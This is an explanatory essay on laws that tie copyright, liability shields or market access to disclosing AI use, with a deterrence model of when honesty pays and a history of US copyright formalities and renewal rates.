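# Making Legal Protection Conditional on Disclosing AI Use

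## What it means to tie legal protection to disclosing AI use

Some laws grant a legal benefit only to people who disclose the AI involvement in something they made, sold or used. The benefit may be copyright or the means of enforcing it, a shield from lawsuits, or permission to put a product on the market. AI involvement means any part an AI system played in making a work, providing a service or reaching a decision, from spell-checking a novel to generating all of it. Such rules are attractive because they seem self-enforcing, since people who want the benefit should tell the truth to get it. It is much less clear whether people do tell the truth, and whether they will keep doing so once AI use is ordinary and hard to detect.

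An illustrator in the United States might draw a car and a deer for a picture book and use an image generator to fill in the forest behind them. To register the picture with the U.S. Copyright Office, which examines copyright claims and keeps the public record of them, she would have to declare the forest. Two of the agency's officials discuss an almost identical picture in *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), the transcript of a public webinar. They say that applicants must declare AI-made material if it would qualify for copyright had a person made it, as the forest would. The illustrator would not have to declare AI use that only sharpened the image or changed the background from green to blue.

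To declare her use of AI, she ticks a box or types a short phrase such as "artwork generated by AI" on a screen headed "Limitation of Claim". This is a disclaimer, a statement in a copyright application in which the applicant gives up any claim to material they did not author. With it, she gets a certificate that covers the car and the deer but not the forest. She could also leave the screen blank, or register the drawing as it stood before she added the forest. The officials recommended this last option as the cleanest claim, and it requires no mention of AI.

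A blank disclosure screen doesn't make examiners suspicious, because blank is the right answer for a wholly original picture. They mostly have to take the applicant's word. The first application for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* named a human author and didn't mention that AI had made the images, and the Copyright Office registered the whole book. It asked questions only after the applicant announced on social media that the registration covered AI artwork. It then cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one for the text and the arrangement. The omission doesn't prove dishonesty, because the Office didn't publish explicit instructions on AI until March 2023, after the first registration. Today, leaving a required answer blank is a false declaration, just as a written denial would be.

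### Conditions and mandates

The illustrator faces this choice only because she wants to register. If she posts the picture online and never files an application, she doesn't have to tell the Copyright Office about the forest. This is typical of a disclosure condition, a rule that lets someone get or keep a legal benefit only if they disclose AI involvement (or, for a developer, how the system works). A disclosure mandate, by contrast, requires disclosure and punishes people who don't comply, whether or not they want any benefit.

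American copyright law has long contained a mandate and a condition on legal protection, neither of them about AI. Both appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, a chapter of the copyright statute. The mandate requires anyone who owns the copyright in a work published in the United States to send two copies to the Office, for the Library of Congress, within three months of publication. An owner who ignores a written demand for the copies risks a fine of up to $250 per work plus the price of the copies, and another $2,500 for wilful or repeated refusal, but keeps the copyright. The condition is registration, which is optional, but an owner who has not applied for it generally cannot sue for infringement of an American work.

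Utah law both requires businesses to disclose their use of AI chatbots and makes a legal protection conditional on disclosure. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business must tell customers they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask, and members of licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked in sensitive exchanges such as medical or financial advice. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. The law also contains a safe harbour, a provision that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability or enforcement. A business is exempt from enforcement of these duties if its chatbot identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation.

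Conditions and mandates encourage honesty differently. The incentive a condition creates depends on how much the benefit is worth to the person. An illustrator who never expects to sue anyone loses little by not registering, while a film studio loses a lot. A mandate applies to both, but it is effective only if an agency notices the failure to disclose and pursues it. Under a condition, defendants in infringement suits may also catch false statements, since they have good reason to look for them in the plaintiff's application. Finding one helps only in limited cases, because by statute a certificate with an error still supports the suit unless the applicant knew of the error and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, would have refused registration if she had known the truth.

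Under a mandate, people may keep quiet to avoid trouble, but under a condition they can also gain a benefit by lying, because the official who grants it sees their statement and not the facts behind it. How tempting this is depends partly on what a liar stands to lose. The law might take away only the part wrongly claimed, or it might impose forfeiture, the loss of the whole protection because of a false or missing statement. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, favours something close to forfeiture. Under its proposal, courts would use the doctrine of copyright misuse to stop an owner who passes off AI material as human from enforcing even the parts a human created.

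### What people get in return

Each of the three benefits has a real example. For copyright, our illustrator met the rule in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and to exclude from the claim anything more than a minimal amount. For liability, a U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), would make AI developers immune from civil suits over certain errors when professionals use their products for clients, provided the developers publish how those products work. For market access, meaning permission to sell, publish or distribute in a country or on a platform, the European Union's 2024 AI regulation requires people who create deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio or video) to disclose the use of AI.

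The European example is the least pure case of conditional protection, because it is formally a mandate and acts as a condition only in the sense that lawful publication depends on the label. Many labelling rules combine the two in this way.

These schemes also differ in what people give up by disclosing. A developer who met the RISE Act's terms would receive the full immunity but lose some secrecy. A publisher who labels a deepfake may publish it but must accept whatever effect the label has on the audience's opinion. The illustrator's certificate covers less if she discloses her AI use, and *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* argues that this gives producers an incentive to hide it. Disclosure takes no right from her, because the law never gave her any in the forest, but she does lose the chance to claim it, which can be worth money.

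### Who tells whom, and what

Debates about disclosure tend to merge three separate questions: who has to speak, to whom, and about what.

The disclosure may come from a creator, a business that uses AI or the system's developer, and each knows different things. The illustrator knows that she drew the car and the deer and that the generator made the forest. The company behind the generator knows how it trained the model but not which parts of the picture she drew. A publisher who buys the picture may know neither. Evidence about one of these groups therefore applies poorly to the others. If the RISE Act became law and worked perfectly, developers would be candid about their models, but a lawyer or doctor could still use those models without telling a client, since the bill's immunity does not depend on the client knowing.

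A creator may have to disclose AI use to a registry, a customer or the general public. The illustrator tells only a government examiner, who has no reason to think less of her, but others may find out because the Office's registrations are easy to search. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* points out that some registrations now state that part of a work is the product of AI. Public disclosure can hurt the person who makes it. In June 2023, a director of Marvel's television series *Secret Invasion* revealed that AI had generated the opening credits. Viewers called this unethical and lazy, and Marvel said in response that AI was one tool among many and that no artist had lost a job over it. This is a disclosure penalty, the loss of trust, sales or standing suffered by someone who truthfully admits using AI. One episode is weak evidence of how large the penalty is, and experiments can measure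 it better.

The rules differ most in what they require people to disclose. Utah requires only that a chatbot be identified as AI. The copyright rule depends on how much of the work AI did, but the Copyright Office accepts a very rough answer. Its officials promised in the webinar that nobody would have to supply a spreadsheet of every use, and "some text generated by AI" is enough for a children's book in which the author used six or seven AI-generated rhyming couplets. The RISE Act would instead require developers to publish the AI system's training data sources, test results and known limitations, the hidden instructions it receives, and the guidance given to the people who rated its answers during training.

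Short, general statements are easy to make, which should encourage people to make them. But people can also easily attach the same boilerplate disclosure to everything, which meets the rule but gives readers little information. Every application could then contain a truthful sentence about AI, yet courts and buyers could be no better informed about how much a human contributed.

### The copyright rules behind the illustrator's choice

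In the United States, copyright arises as soon as an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as paper or a saved file. Authors do not have to register to have protection, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's FAQ page *Copyright in General*. Registration, like notice and renewal, is a formality, meaning a procedural step on which copyright or its enforcement depends. Formalities once determined whether copyright existed, so a work published without a copyright notice before March 1989 could fall into the public domain. For new works, they now affect only enforcement.

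That effect is still considerable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* sets out what registration adds:

- The owner of an American work can file an infringement suit only after the Office has registered the claim or refused it. Most foreign works are exempt from this rule.
- An owner can seek statutory damages (sums set by law, with no need to prove the actual loss) and attorneys' fees only if registration came before the infringement or within three months of publication.
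- A certificate issued before publication or within five years after it counts in court as evidence that the copyright is valid and the stated facts are true, until the other side shows otherwise.

For an illustrator with modest sales, the damages and fees probably matter more, since her provable losses may not cover a lawyer's bill. An applicant refused by the Office may still sue after notifying the Register, but without a certificate to rely on.

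She also needs to know the human authorship requirement, under which copyright covers only expression created by a human. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2025 against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his own AI system as the author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Thaler claimed no human contribution, so his case settled little about pictures made partly by a human and partly by AI. The U.S. Copyright Office addresses those in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It concludes that authors can use AI as an assisting tool without losing protection, and that human expression keeps its copyright when it appears alongside AI material. It also concludes that prompts alone, given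 how current systems work, do not give the user enough control to count as authorship.

Jason Allen, who won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with an image made in the generator Midjourney, is contesting that last point. He says he tried more than 600 prompts. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026), he did not disclose the AI in his application, but the Copyright Office knew of the picture from its prize and refused registration when he would not exclude the Midjourney material. His lawsuit was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office says Allen could probably have registered the picture if he had simply agreed to a disclaimer.

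Under these rules, the illustrator would gain no right in the forest by staying silent about her use of AI. Robert Kasunic, the Office's director of registration policy, said in the 2023 webinar that even if a certificate survives a challenge, its holder cannot base an infringement claim on AI material she failed to disclose. But the illustrator would have a certificate with no visible limits, which a publisher may take at face value and an opponent in court would have to work to undermine.

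### When honesty lasts

A disclosure condition gives people a durable honesty incentive if it leads them to make truthful statements about their AI use, and they keep doing so when AI use is common, detection is imperfect and people stand to lose something by admitting it, all at the same time. Much of the early experience with AI disclosure comes from settings where at least one of these three pressures was absent.

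In June 2023 the Copyright Office knew of fewer than 100 claims involving generative AI, few enough for examiners to write to applicants one by one. By January 2026 it had granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI, and it examines about half a million applications a year. Many applicants therefore do disclose their use of AI, but their share of all applicants who used AI is unknown, because nobody has counted those who didn't disclose it.

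In the known cases of omission, the applicants were open about using AI, at least outside the form. The Office learned about *Zarya of the Dawn* from the applicant's own announcement and about Allen's picture from a publicised prize. Its 2023 guidance mentions other applicants who did not disclose AI material but named the AI tool in the title or the acknowledgements. Applicants who want to hide their use of AI will behave differently, and the early record contains almost no information about them.

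No single kind of evidence is enough. Successful lies don't show up in registries or court files, so records of what people declared need checking against an independent measure of what they did. Scientific publishing comes closest to having one, because researchers can compare authors' declarations with signs of AI use in the text. Audits of labelling rules attempt something similar for online content. Neither method can easily separate the effect of the rule from other differences between honest and dishonest people. Experiments can, but usually with small stakes and over a few minutes or weeks. The only evidence on behaviour over decades comes from older regimes, such as copyright formalities, the patent applicant's duty of candour and programmes that granted immunity in return for disclosure, all of which dealt with facts other than AI use. Researchers can use economic theory to work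 out when lying is worthwhile, and so which of these differences in stakes, duration and subject matter should affect behaviour. Whether lying is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of getting caught, so tests of AI detectors are also relevant, including how often they produce false positives by identifying human-made material as AI-made.

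## The economic theory: when a disclosure condition makes honesty pay

Five quantities determine whether the illustrator with the AI-made forest gains by lying on her form. Suppose for now that she cares only about money and values a gamble at its average payoff.

- V is what full protection would earn her, in licence fees and settlements.
- a is the fraction of V she loses by admitting AI use.
- m is her disclosure penalty in dollars, such as sales lost to buyers who dislike AI.
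- p is the chance that someone discovers and proves a false declaration.
- F is the fine for making one.

She ends up with V − aV − m if she tells the truth and keeps V if she lies and nobody finds out. If someone does find out, her loss depends on the law.

Under a forfeiture rule she loses all of V and pays F as well. A lie then costs her p(V + F) on average, while the truth costs aV + m for certain. Honesty pays when

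p > (aV + m) / (V + F)

Under a partial-loss rule she gives up only the AI part, which she should never have claimed, and pays the fine. Honesty then pays when

p > (aV + m) / (aV + F)

Suppose full protection is worth $10,000 and admitting that AI made the forest costs her 60% of that. Suppose also that the disclosure penalty is $1,000 and the fine is $2,500, Utah's maximum for one violation of its chatbot law. Telling the truth then costs her $7,000. Under forfeiture, she would lose $12,500 if caught lying, so honesty pays if the chance of discovery is above 56%. Under partial loss, she would lose only $8,500, so the chance must be above 82%.

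V is a sum of money, not a legal entitlement, so it includes any fees that an unlimited certificate brings in for the forest.

The partial-loss rule can't deter lying when the fine is no bigger than the disclosure penalty. Even a liar who is certain to be caught only gives up the AI part, as she would have if she had been honest, and pays a fine no bigger than the market loss she avoided. This assumes that exposure doesn't also hurt her sales, which is reasonable if an office quietly corrects its register or the truth comes out after the book has sold. If exposure costs her the same $1,000 as an admission, the threshold in the example falls from 82% to 74%, and any fine above zero can deter her if the chance of discovery is high enough.

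The thresholds move a good deal with the other numbers:

| Case (V = $10,000, F = $2,500) | Forfeiture | Partial loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI made everything (a = 1, m = $1,000) | 88% | 88% |
| The illustrator (a = 0.6, m = $1,000) | 56% | 82% |
| Same picture, no disclosure penalty (m = 0) | 48% | 71% |
| Same picture, larger disclosure penalty (m = $3,000) | 72% | none high enough |
| Minor AI use (a = 0.1, m = $1,000) | 16% | 57% |
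| Admission costs no protection (a = 0, m = $1,000) | 8% | 40% |

Forfeiture most strongly deters people who hide a little AI use, because they stand to lose protection for a lot of human work. It adds no deterrence for someone whose work is entirely AI-made. It also gives someone who has already decided to lie no reason to lie less, since she loses the same protection if caught, whether she hid one AI-made element or many.

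False positives can lead people to admit to AI they never used. An illustrator who drew everything by hand still faces some chance that an opponent will persuade a court that she used AI. A truthful denial puts V + F at risk, whereas a false admission costs aV + m, so she does better to make the false admission once the false positive rate passes the same threshold. A forfeiture rule therefore gets the truth from both illustrators only if the threshold is above the false positive rate and below the detection rate. With a threshold of 56%, the illustrator who drew by hand can fairly safely tell the truth. But if the form accepts a vague line about AI tools that costs her only $250 in all, the threshold drops to 2%. A false positive rate of 3% then makes it sensible for everybody to include the line, so boilerplate disclosure can arise even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

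### Deterrence, and why a bigger fine is a poor substitute for detection

The inequality is a small application of deterrence theory. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice, in which people offend when the expected benefit is greater than what they could get by using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

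Raising the chance of conviction by some percentage and cutting the punishment by the same percentage leaves the expected loss unchanged. This change does not affect someone indifferent to risk, but it deters someone who dislikes risk less and someone who enjoys risk more. Judges commonly say that certainty deters better than severity, and Becker pointed out that this implies offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they actually face. State-level data on seven major felonies were consistent with this. But these offenders' attitudes to risk are a poor guide to those of illustrators, and a freelancer who dreads losing her whole copyright may stay honest at a lower chance of discovery than the inequality requires.

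Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best to let the chance of conviction fall almost to zero and raise the fine to compensate, because police and courts cost money while a fine only transfers it. For the illustrator, this leads to absurd fines. With forfeiture, keeping her honest would take a fine of more than $60,000 at a 10% chance of discovery, $130,000 at 5%, and $690,000 at 1%, all for a picture whose protection is worth $10,000. She could not pay such a fine, so it would deter her less, and a false positive would ruin an innocent person. A legislature can therefore use harsher penalties to make up for slightly weak detection, but not for very weak detection.

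### Benefits that shrink and benefits that are earned

The illustrator's benefit shrinks when she discloses, whereas a business gets nothing from a safe harbour until it discloses. Let V now stand for the value of the legal protection and m for everything the business loses by disclosing, including secrecy. The business gains V − m if it discloses and zero if it stays silent, so it discloses whenever V is greater than m. The chance of discovery doesn't affect this choice, because a business that stays silent has no benefit to lose.

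Detection matters only for what the business says. A developer might publish flattering test results and leave out a known defect. If it would lose the shield and pay a fine when caught, and lying would save it all of m, it is better off being honest when p exceeds m / (V + F). This is the forfeiture formula with a = 0, and the same figures give a threshold of 8% instead of 56%. An enforcer that catches one lie in ten would therefore be enough to deter the developer, but far from enough to deter the illustrator.

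Disclosure then depends on V being larger than m. V is only as large as the liability the shield removes, so immunity from lawsuits that nobody brings is worth nothing. The businesses with the most to hide also have the largest m. Suppose a shield is worth $10 million to each of two developers. One has a clean safety record and would lose $1 million by publishing its test results, while the other has alarming results and would lose $15 million. Only the first will disclose. The public gets no documents about the more worrying system, though it may draw conclusions from seeing the second developer turn down a valuable shield.

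### Unravelling: when silence gives people away

In 1981 two economists worked out when such conclusions are strong enough to force everybody to speak. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may not lie, but he may say nothing, or say "at least three". If he had six apples, he could say "at least six" and charge more, so buyers take every statement to describe the worst box consistent with it. A silent seller would get the price of an empty box, so the seller states the exact number, a result economists call unravelling.

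Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal them but not misreport them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman holds back is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. The result holds only if communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

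If the theory's assumptions held for AI use, no statute would need to require disclosure. Artists who work by hand would prove it, and buyers would treat everything else as AI-made. But several of the assumptions fail, some of them badly.

Grossman's argument covers only claims that an outsider can easily check, such as a doctor's class standing, and not a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. "Made by a human" is closer to the boast, because nobody can be sure from a finished picture who drew it. Where quality is uncheckable, he argued, a warranty on some visible event can take the place of a checkable claim. A car buyer can't inspect the welding but can tell when the car breaks down. An illustrator could likewise promise to refund her publisher if a court ever refuses to enforce the copyright because of AI material. Forfeiture amounts to a similar warranty that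 the law writes into every certificate. But both warranties depend on a court ruling, and most pictures never reach court.

Buyers also have to treat silence as bad news, and in practice many don't. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete. Makers of healthy food tend to volunteer nutrition labels while makers of unhealthy food tend not to, and only compulsory labels changed what people bought. The paper also warns that AI suppliers can publish favourable benchmark scores and say little about limitations or safety risks. Any safe harbour with loosely drafted disclosure terms faces the same danger.

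Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, lists further ways in which unravelling can fail, and each has a counterpart here:

- Sellers may not all want to push buyers in the same direction. Some clients look down on AI use, while others would pay extra for a studio that has mastered it.
- The audience may not know whether the seller has the information. A publisher who bought a picture may honestly not know how the artist made it, which gives cover to publishers who do know.
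- Disclosure may cost something. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full unravelling can occur only if the benefit of disclosing covers its cost almost surely, meaning for all but a negligible share of sellers. Artists who keep no drafts and would have to film themselves at work to prove anything are probably numerous enough to break that condition.

Rappoport proves that an audience judges an incomplete disclosure more harshly when it believes the speaker holds more evidence, whatever the audience's own preferences. He mentions research finding that American jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence. Provenance records could have a similar effect on pictures. If drawing software routinely saved a signed history of each file, buyers would come to expect one and would be suspicious of a picture without it. This is one of the few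 forces in the theory that could strengthen honesty over time. It depends, however, on the records being hard to forge, because Rappoport assumes that speakers can withhold evidence but cannot invent it. The suspicion would also be unfair to people whose tools keep no history.

### Changing what silence means

Lawmakers can attach a legal consequence to silence instead of waiting for buyers to become suspicious of it. In a 1989 *Yale Law Journal* article on gaps in contracts, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap with a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party speaks up to avoid it. They called such terms penalty defaults. Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused the miller his lost profits because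 the carrier had no reason to foresee them. Under that rule, a miller who would lose a lot from a late delivery has a reason to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

A safe harbour fits this pattern well, because ordinary liability is an unwelcome default that the developer escapes by supplying information. The copyright form has the opposite default, since leaving the screen blank means the work is wholly human, which is the most favourable answer for the applicant. The Copyright Office could reverse this by treating any part of a work as AI-made until the applicant states that a person made it.

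Reversing the default would help less than it seems to. A carrier can believe a miller who says his parcel is urgent, because a miller with a routine parcel would pay more for nothing by saying so. An AI user, however, has every reason to claim that she drew the forest herself. Under the new default she would have to lie outright instead of just omitting her AI use, and some people would balk at that. It would also be harder to plead an innocent mistake, which matters because American law excuses errors the applicant didn't know about. But p, F and the rest of the inequality would be unchanged. Proposals to withdraw enforcement from owners who overclaim, such as the one in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, would change a different term, the amount a liar stands to lose.

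### What happens as detection weakens and AI use spreads

A rule can make honesty the better choice when it is introduced and stop doing so a few years later, even if it is never amended. The simplest cause is a fall in p. Becker approximated enforcement activity as the number of offences multiplied by the share that end in conviction, so on a fixed budget that share falls as offences increase. Suppose the Copyright Office checked applications at random and every check revealed the truth. With half a million applications a year, it would need 280,000 full investigations to reach the illustrator's 56%.

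Investigators who can pick out suspicious cases need far fewer checks, but their success depends on how many people lie. Suppose an office can expose 600 false declarations a year, under a forfeiture rule with the same 56% threshold. If only 1,000 applicants use AI, the office would catch 60% of them even if they all lied, so each is better off being honest whatever the others do. With 10,000 AI users, there are two stable outcomes. If nearly everyone is honest, the office catches the few who lie, so honesty remains the better choice. If everyone lies, the office catches only 6% of them, so lying is the better choice. A period of slack enforcement could shift applicants from the honest outcome to the dishonest one, and restoring the old budget would not reverse the shift.

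The fraction lost by admission, a, would fall towards zero if courts began to treat careful prompting as authorship, and the forfeiture threshold would drop to 8%. If creators instead let AI do more of each work and the law did not change, a would rise towards one and the threshold towards 88%. Lowering a makes honesty easier without extra policing, but the law can do it only by protecting more machine-made material. The false positive problem also returns once admission forfeits almost no protection, because anyone afraid of a wrongful accusation may as well admit to some AI use.

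Universal AI use mainly affects m. Suppose buyers pay $1,000 less for a picture they know to be AI-assisted, and discount a picture sold without a disclosure according to how likely they think AI use is. If they believe one in ten undisclosed pictures involved AI, they pay $100 less for each, so disclosing AI use costs the artist $900. If they believe nine in ten did, disclosing costs only $100. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) makes the related point that where people think AI use is widespread, they may see an individual's claim of no AI use as a suspicious denial.

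This is unravelling again, except that the market reward for lying is highest when nearly everybody else tells the truth. When AI users are honest, pictures without a disclosure really are human-made, so buyers stop discounting them and a lie becomes worth the full $1,000. Stigma alone is therefore unlikely to keep everyone honest. The legal loss aV doesn't depend on what buyers believe, and it makes up $6,000 of the illustrator's $7,000 cost of honesty. Even if nobody minded AI use, she would stay honest under forfeiture only if the chance of discovery were at least 48%.

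*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of voluntary disclosure. It argues that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable because the burden falls on the discloser while the benefit goes to the scientific system as a whole. The arithmetic above supports this as long as researchers lose little by not disclosing.

*AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared a stigma model with data on economics working papers, and the model fit the data poorly. It assumes that each author bears a fixed personal burden for staying silent, while the team shares the stigma of admitting AI use. The model therefore predicts that larger teams disclose more, but in the raw data solo authors disclosed most often. The model can produce the opposite pattern if authors differ in their attitudes and must all agree to disclose, because a larger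 team is more likely to include someone who objects. The mismatch doesn't refute the idea of stigma, because the data can't separate reluctance to disclose from differences in who used AI. But it is a reason to be wary of simple predictions about who will disclose.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled an enforcer with its own incentives, an online platform that takes a commission from creators. Creators can work by hand, use AI and label it, or use AI and hide it. Viewers credit labelled AI work with only part of its value, and that share varies by creator. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI, the creator suffers that discount, a further loss of trust and a penalty set by the platform.

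The paper's illustrative figures include a detector that is right 60% of the time and a trust loss that removes a fifth of whatever value viewers still credit. If AI also halves production costs, the formulas give three stages as AI work becomes more valuable relative to human work. Until AI work is worth 1.3 times as much as human work, every AI user is honest, with a penalty where needed. Between 1.3 and about 1.9 times, the platform tolerates some concealment, because a penalty harsh enough to end it would also drive away content that earns money. Beyond that, every creator uses AI, the best penalty is zero, and only about 23% of creators label their work, those whose viewers credit labelled AI work with at least 77% of its value.

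Over most of the range, the platform prefers no disclosure rule. It gains from one only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. Even then, creators as a group earn less under the rule. Disclosure raises the average quality of content only while AI work is worse than human work. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) finds that even perfect watermarks, which mark AI output so that software can recognise it, would have an ambiguous effect on overall welfare that depends on how the market is organised.

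The result in Wu and colleagues applies best to labelling rules that platforms enforce, since a copyright office earns no commission on AI content and so lacks that reason to relax enforcement. The model also assumes that viewers value unlabelled work fully however common AI becomes, so it leaves out the suspicion of unlabelled work that might help keep creators honest. On the other hand, it holds the detector's accuracy fixed as AI improves, which probably overstates the enforcer's ability to catch undisclosed use.

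Many people will also never use the protection they register for. Suppose the illustrator's copyright is worth $10,000 to her only if she goes to court, the chance of that is 2%, and a lie comes to light only there. If admission carries no disclosure penalty, the 2% doesn't affect her choice, because it reduces the gain from lying and the risk of exposure in the same proportion. Honesty pays if defendants would expose more than 48% of such lies, which is plausible when they have money at stake. But she would bear a disclosure penalty immediately and for certain. If it exceeds $130, lying is better for her than honesty even if defendants would expose every lie. If it exceeds $80, honest registration is worth less to her than not registering at all, so an illustrator unwilling to lie would stay away and the Office would learn nothing.

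By contrast, a film studio that faces the same $1,000 disclosure penalty but has an even chance of ending up in court does better by being honest if defendants would expose more than 64% of lies.

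## The historical record: copyright formalities and the patent duty of candour

For 188 years, American authors could lose their copyright by skipping a required step. Samuelson (2016) dates that period from the first federal copyright statute, in 1790, to 1978, when a new act replaced the fixed terms that owners had to renew. The steps had nothing to do with how anyone made a work, but they are the longest-running example of a legal protection that people had to claim in a set way or lose, and officials counted how many people claimed it. Patent law also has decades of punishing applicants for hiding facts from an examiner, which the copyright record mostly lacks.

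### Notice, registration, deposit and renewal

Under the 1790 act, an author had to register with a federal court, run a notice in a newspaper for four weeks and send a copy to the Secretary of State, according to The Chronicle Review's *How to Reform Copyright* (2021). Protection lasted 14 years, and an author who was still alive could register again for another 14. Congress soon required a notice in the book itself as well. By 1909 it had lengthened both terms to 28 years and dropped the newspaper notice, which left four formalities: notice, registration, deposit and renewal.

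The copyright formalities carried very different risks. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law Revision* (1961), a report to Congress, explains that a work published without a notice generally fell into the public domain. Courts had also voided copyrights because the notice was in the wrong form or place, though they had become more lenient. When the distributor of the 1968 horror film *Night of the Living Dead* changed its title, the new title card left out the notice, and anyone has been free to copy the film ever since. The renewal rule was almost as strict. An owner had to apply during the 28th year, and a late application had no effect.

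Deposit worked differently. The statute told owners to send copies "promptly" after publication, but the Supreme Court decided in 1939 that even a long delay did not harm the copyright. Owners could therefore wait until the Register of Copyrights demanded the copies or until they wanted to sue someone. Those who ignored a formal demand lost the copyright and had to pay a fine. But the Register could not find every published work, and sent two or three requests before making a formal demand. Only four or five owners a year lost their copyright this way, and many works were never deposited.

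A missing notice destroyed a copyright without any official action, because anyone holding the book could see that the notice was missing. Failure to deposit copies had that effect only if an official noticed and pursued the matter. An omitted AI statement is much more like a missing deposit.

Congress dismantled most of this system in less than twenty years. For new works, the 1976 Copyright Act (in force from 1978) replaced the renewable terms with a single term of the author's life plus 50 years. It also let owners who had left out the notice save their copyright, usually by registering within five years and making a reasonable effort to add the notice to later copies. Notice became optional in March 1989, when the United States joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. In 1992 Congress made renewal automatic for older works still in their first term.

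A 1994 law then restored copyright in foreign works that were still protected at home but had lost protection in the United States, mostly through a missing notice or renewal. American works that had lost protection in the same way stayed in the public domain.

### Who renewed, and who forgot

*Indefinitely Renewable Copyright* (Landes and Posner, 2003) compares each year's renewals with the registrations made 28 years earlier. Owners renewed fewer than 11% of the copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964. The yearly rate rose from 3% in 1914 to 22% in 1991, the last year before renewal became automatic. The fee was 50 cents until 1928 and no more than $6 until 1990, so after 28 years most copyrights were probably worth less to their owners than the fee and an hour's paperwork.

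The Copyright Office's own figures show the same rise, from about 3.5% in 1910 to nearly 15% by 1959. The Office also found that owners had renewed 7% of the "books" registered in fiscal year 1932, and for decades writers misquoted this, its best-known figure, as the renewal rate for books. Carlstone et al., in *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*, went back to the printed catalogues and found that the category also included pamphlets, advertisements, telephone directories and newspaper articles. They put the rate for actual books at 26% to 33%.

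The correction strengthens the idea that renewal sorted works by value. Owners renewed 28% of the titles the Office had listed as important books, but only about 2% of the entries in the pamphlet volume, where nearly half the entries were advertisements and product manuals. Landes and Posner found a similar pattern across art forms, with renewal rates averaging 32% for music, 8% for books (again including pamphlets) and 3% for graphic arts. A song can earn money for decades, while an advertising layout loses its value when the campaign ends.

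Not every loss of copyright was deliberate, though. In one six-month period around 1960, the Copyright Office rejected 102 of just over 10,000 renewal applications because they came too late. That 1% excludes owners who knew they had missed the deadline and didn't apply, and those who never knew there was one. Missing notices led to more rejections. The Office was rejecting about 6,000 applications a year, and in 35% of those cases the work lacked the required notice. That is roughly 2,100 applications a year from people who wanted copyright enough to apply and pay a fee, but had already lost it. The 1961 report acknowledged that owners had lost copyright unwittingly in "a significant number of instances".

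According to Phenomenal World (2019), even experts such as the Harvard Law Review Association made mistakes with the formalities, and the law professor John Kernochan called the penalty of forfeiture "barbaric in its impact" because it could wipe out years of creative work. Landes and Posner concede that they cannot distinguish owners who forgot from those who chose not to act. They wanted separate figures for corporate owners, who are less likely to forget, but had none.

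The graphic-arts renewal rate is the most relevant to illustrators and the hardest to interpret. Commercial art dominated the category, and most of it was ephemeral. But as Landes and Posner point out, a photographer with fifty pictures from one event had to pay fifty fees. The low rate may therefore partly reflect how many small works a visual artist produces.

Small fees also had a surprisingly large effect on registration. Landes and Posner estimate that a 25% increase in the fee would cut registrations by about 5%, even though the fee averaged only about $20 in 2000 dollars. The exact number deserves little trust because it comes from one national series over ninety years in which the law changed repeatedly, but the direction is plausible. Any extra question on the form, including one about AI, adds effort and will deter some honest creators with modest sales.

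### The argument over reviving formalities

The case for bringing formalities back starts with how they sorted works. Sprigman (2004), in *Reform(aliz)ing Copyright*, argued that they left works nobody valued free for all to use and showed who owned the rest. Personanondata (2011), a publishing blog, reproduces Sprigman's calculation that the effective copyright term in the twentieth century was 32 years, because so few owners renewed. If 15% of owners renewed a 28-year term for another 28 years, the average would be about 32 years. Today every snapshot is protected for its maker's life plus 70 years, and someone who wants to reuse an old one may be unable to find an owner to ask.

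Landes and Posner blame the difficulty of tracing copyright owners more on the lack of a registry than on the long copyright term. Without a public land register, a buyer could not trace the owner of a field, just as a publisher could not trace Homer's heirs. They suggest letting owners renew copyright as often as they like, for a fee, and requiring a copyright notice where practical.

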